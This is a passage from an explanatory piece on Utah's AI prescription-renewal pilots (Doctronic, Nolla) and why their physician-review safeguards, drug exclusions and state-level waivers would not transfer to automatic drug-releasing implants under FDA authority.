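The acne patients can also override the treatment themselves. Even when no physician has seen the prescription, the patient has to collect the cream and apply each dose, and can stop if it stings. An automatic implant would take away that override because it releases the drug without anyone acting, so reducing the physician's role would remove more protection than it does in Utah.

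In Utah's earlier pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) states that patients and pharmacists can always request a physician's review, and that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician. An implant clinic could offer the same right to a review, with someone on call at night. But according to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, the pilot excludes controlled drugs, pain medicines and injectable drugs, so it does not cover morphine and insulin, the drugs most relevant to implanted systems.

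Utah's legal method wouldn't work for an implant either. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office and the relevant state agency can temporarily adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product. Utah set aside its licensed-prescriber requirement for Nolla. A state can't waive the FDA's authority over medical devices, so a company would still need federal permission to test or sell its implant.

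Nolla's prescriptions also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. If an implant company did the same, a doctor could appear responsible for thousands of doses they had not seen and could not have stopped. The record should instead name the clinician who set the limits and the software version that chose each dose.
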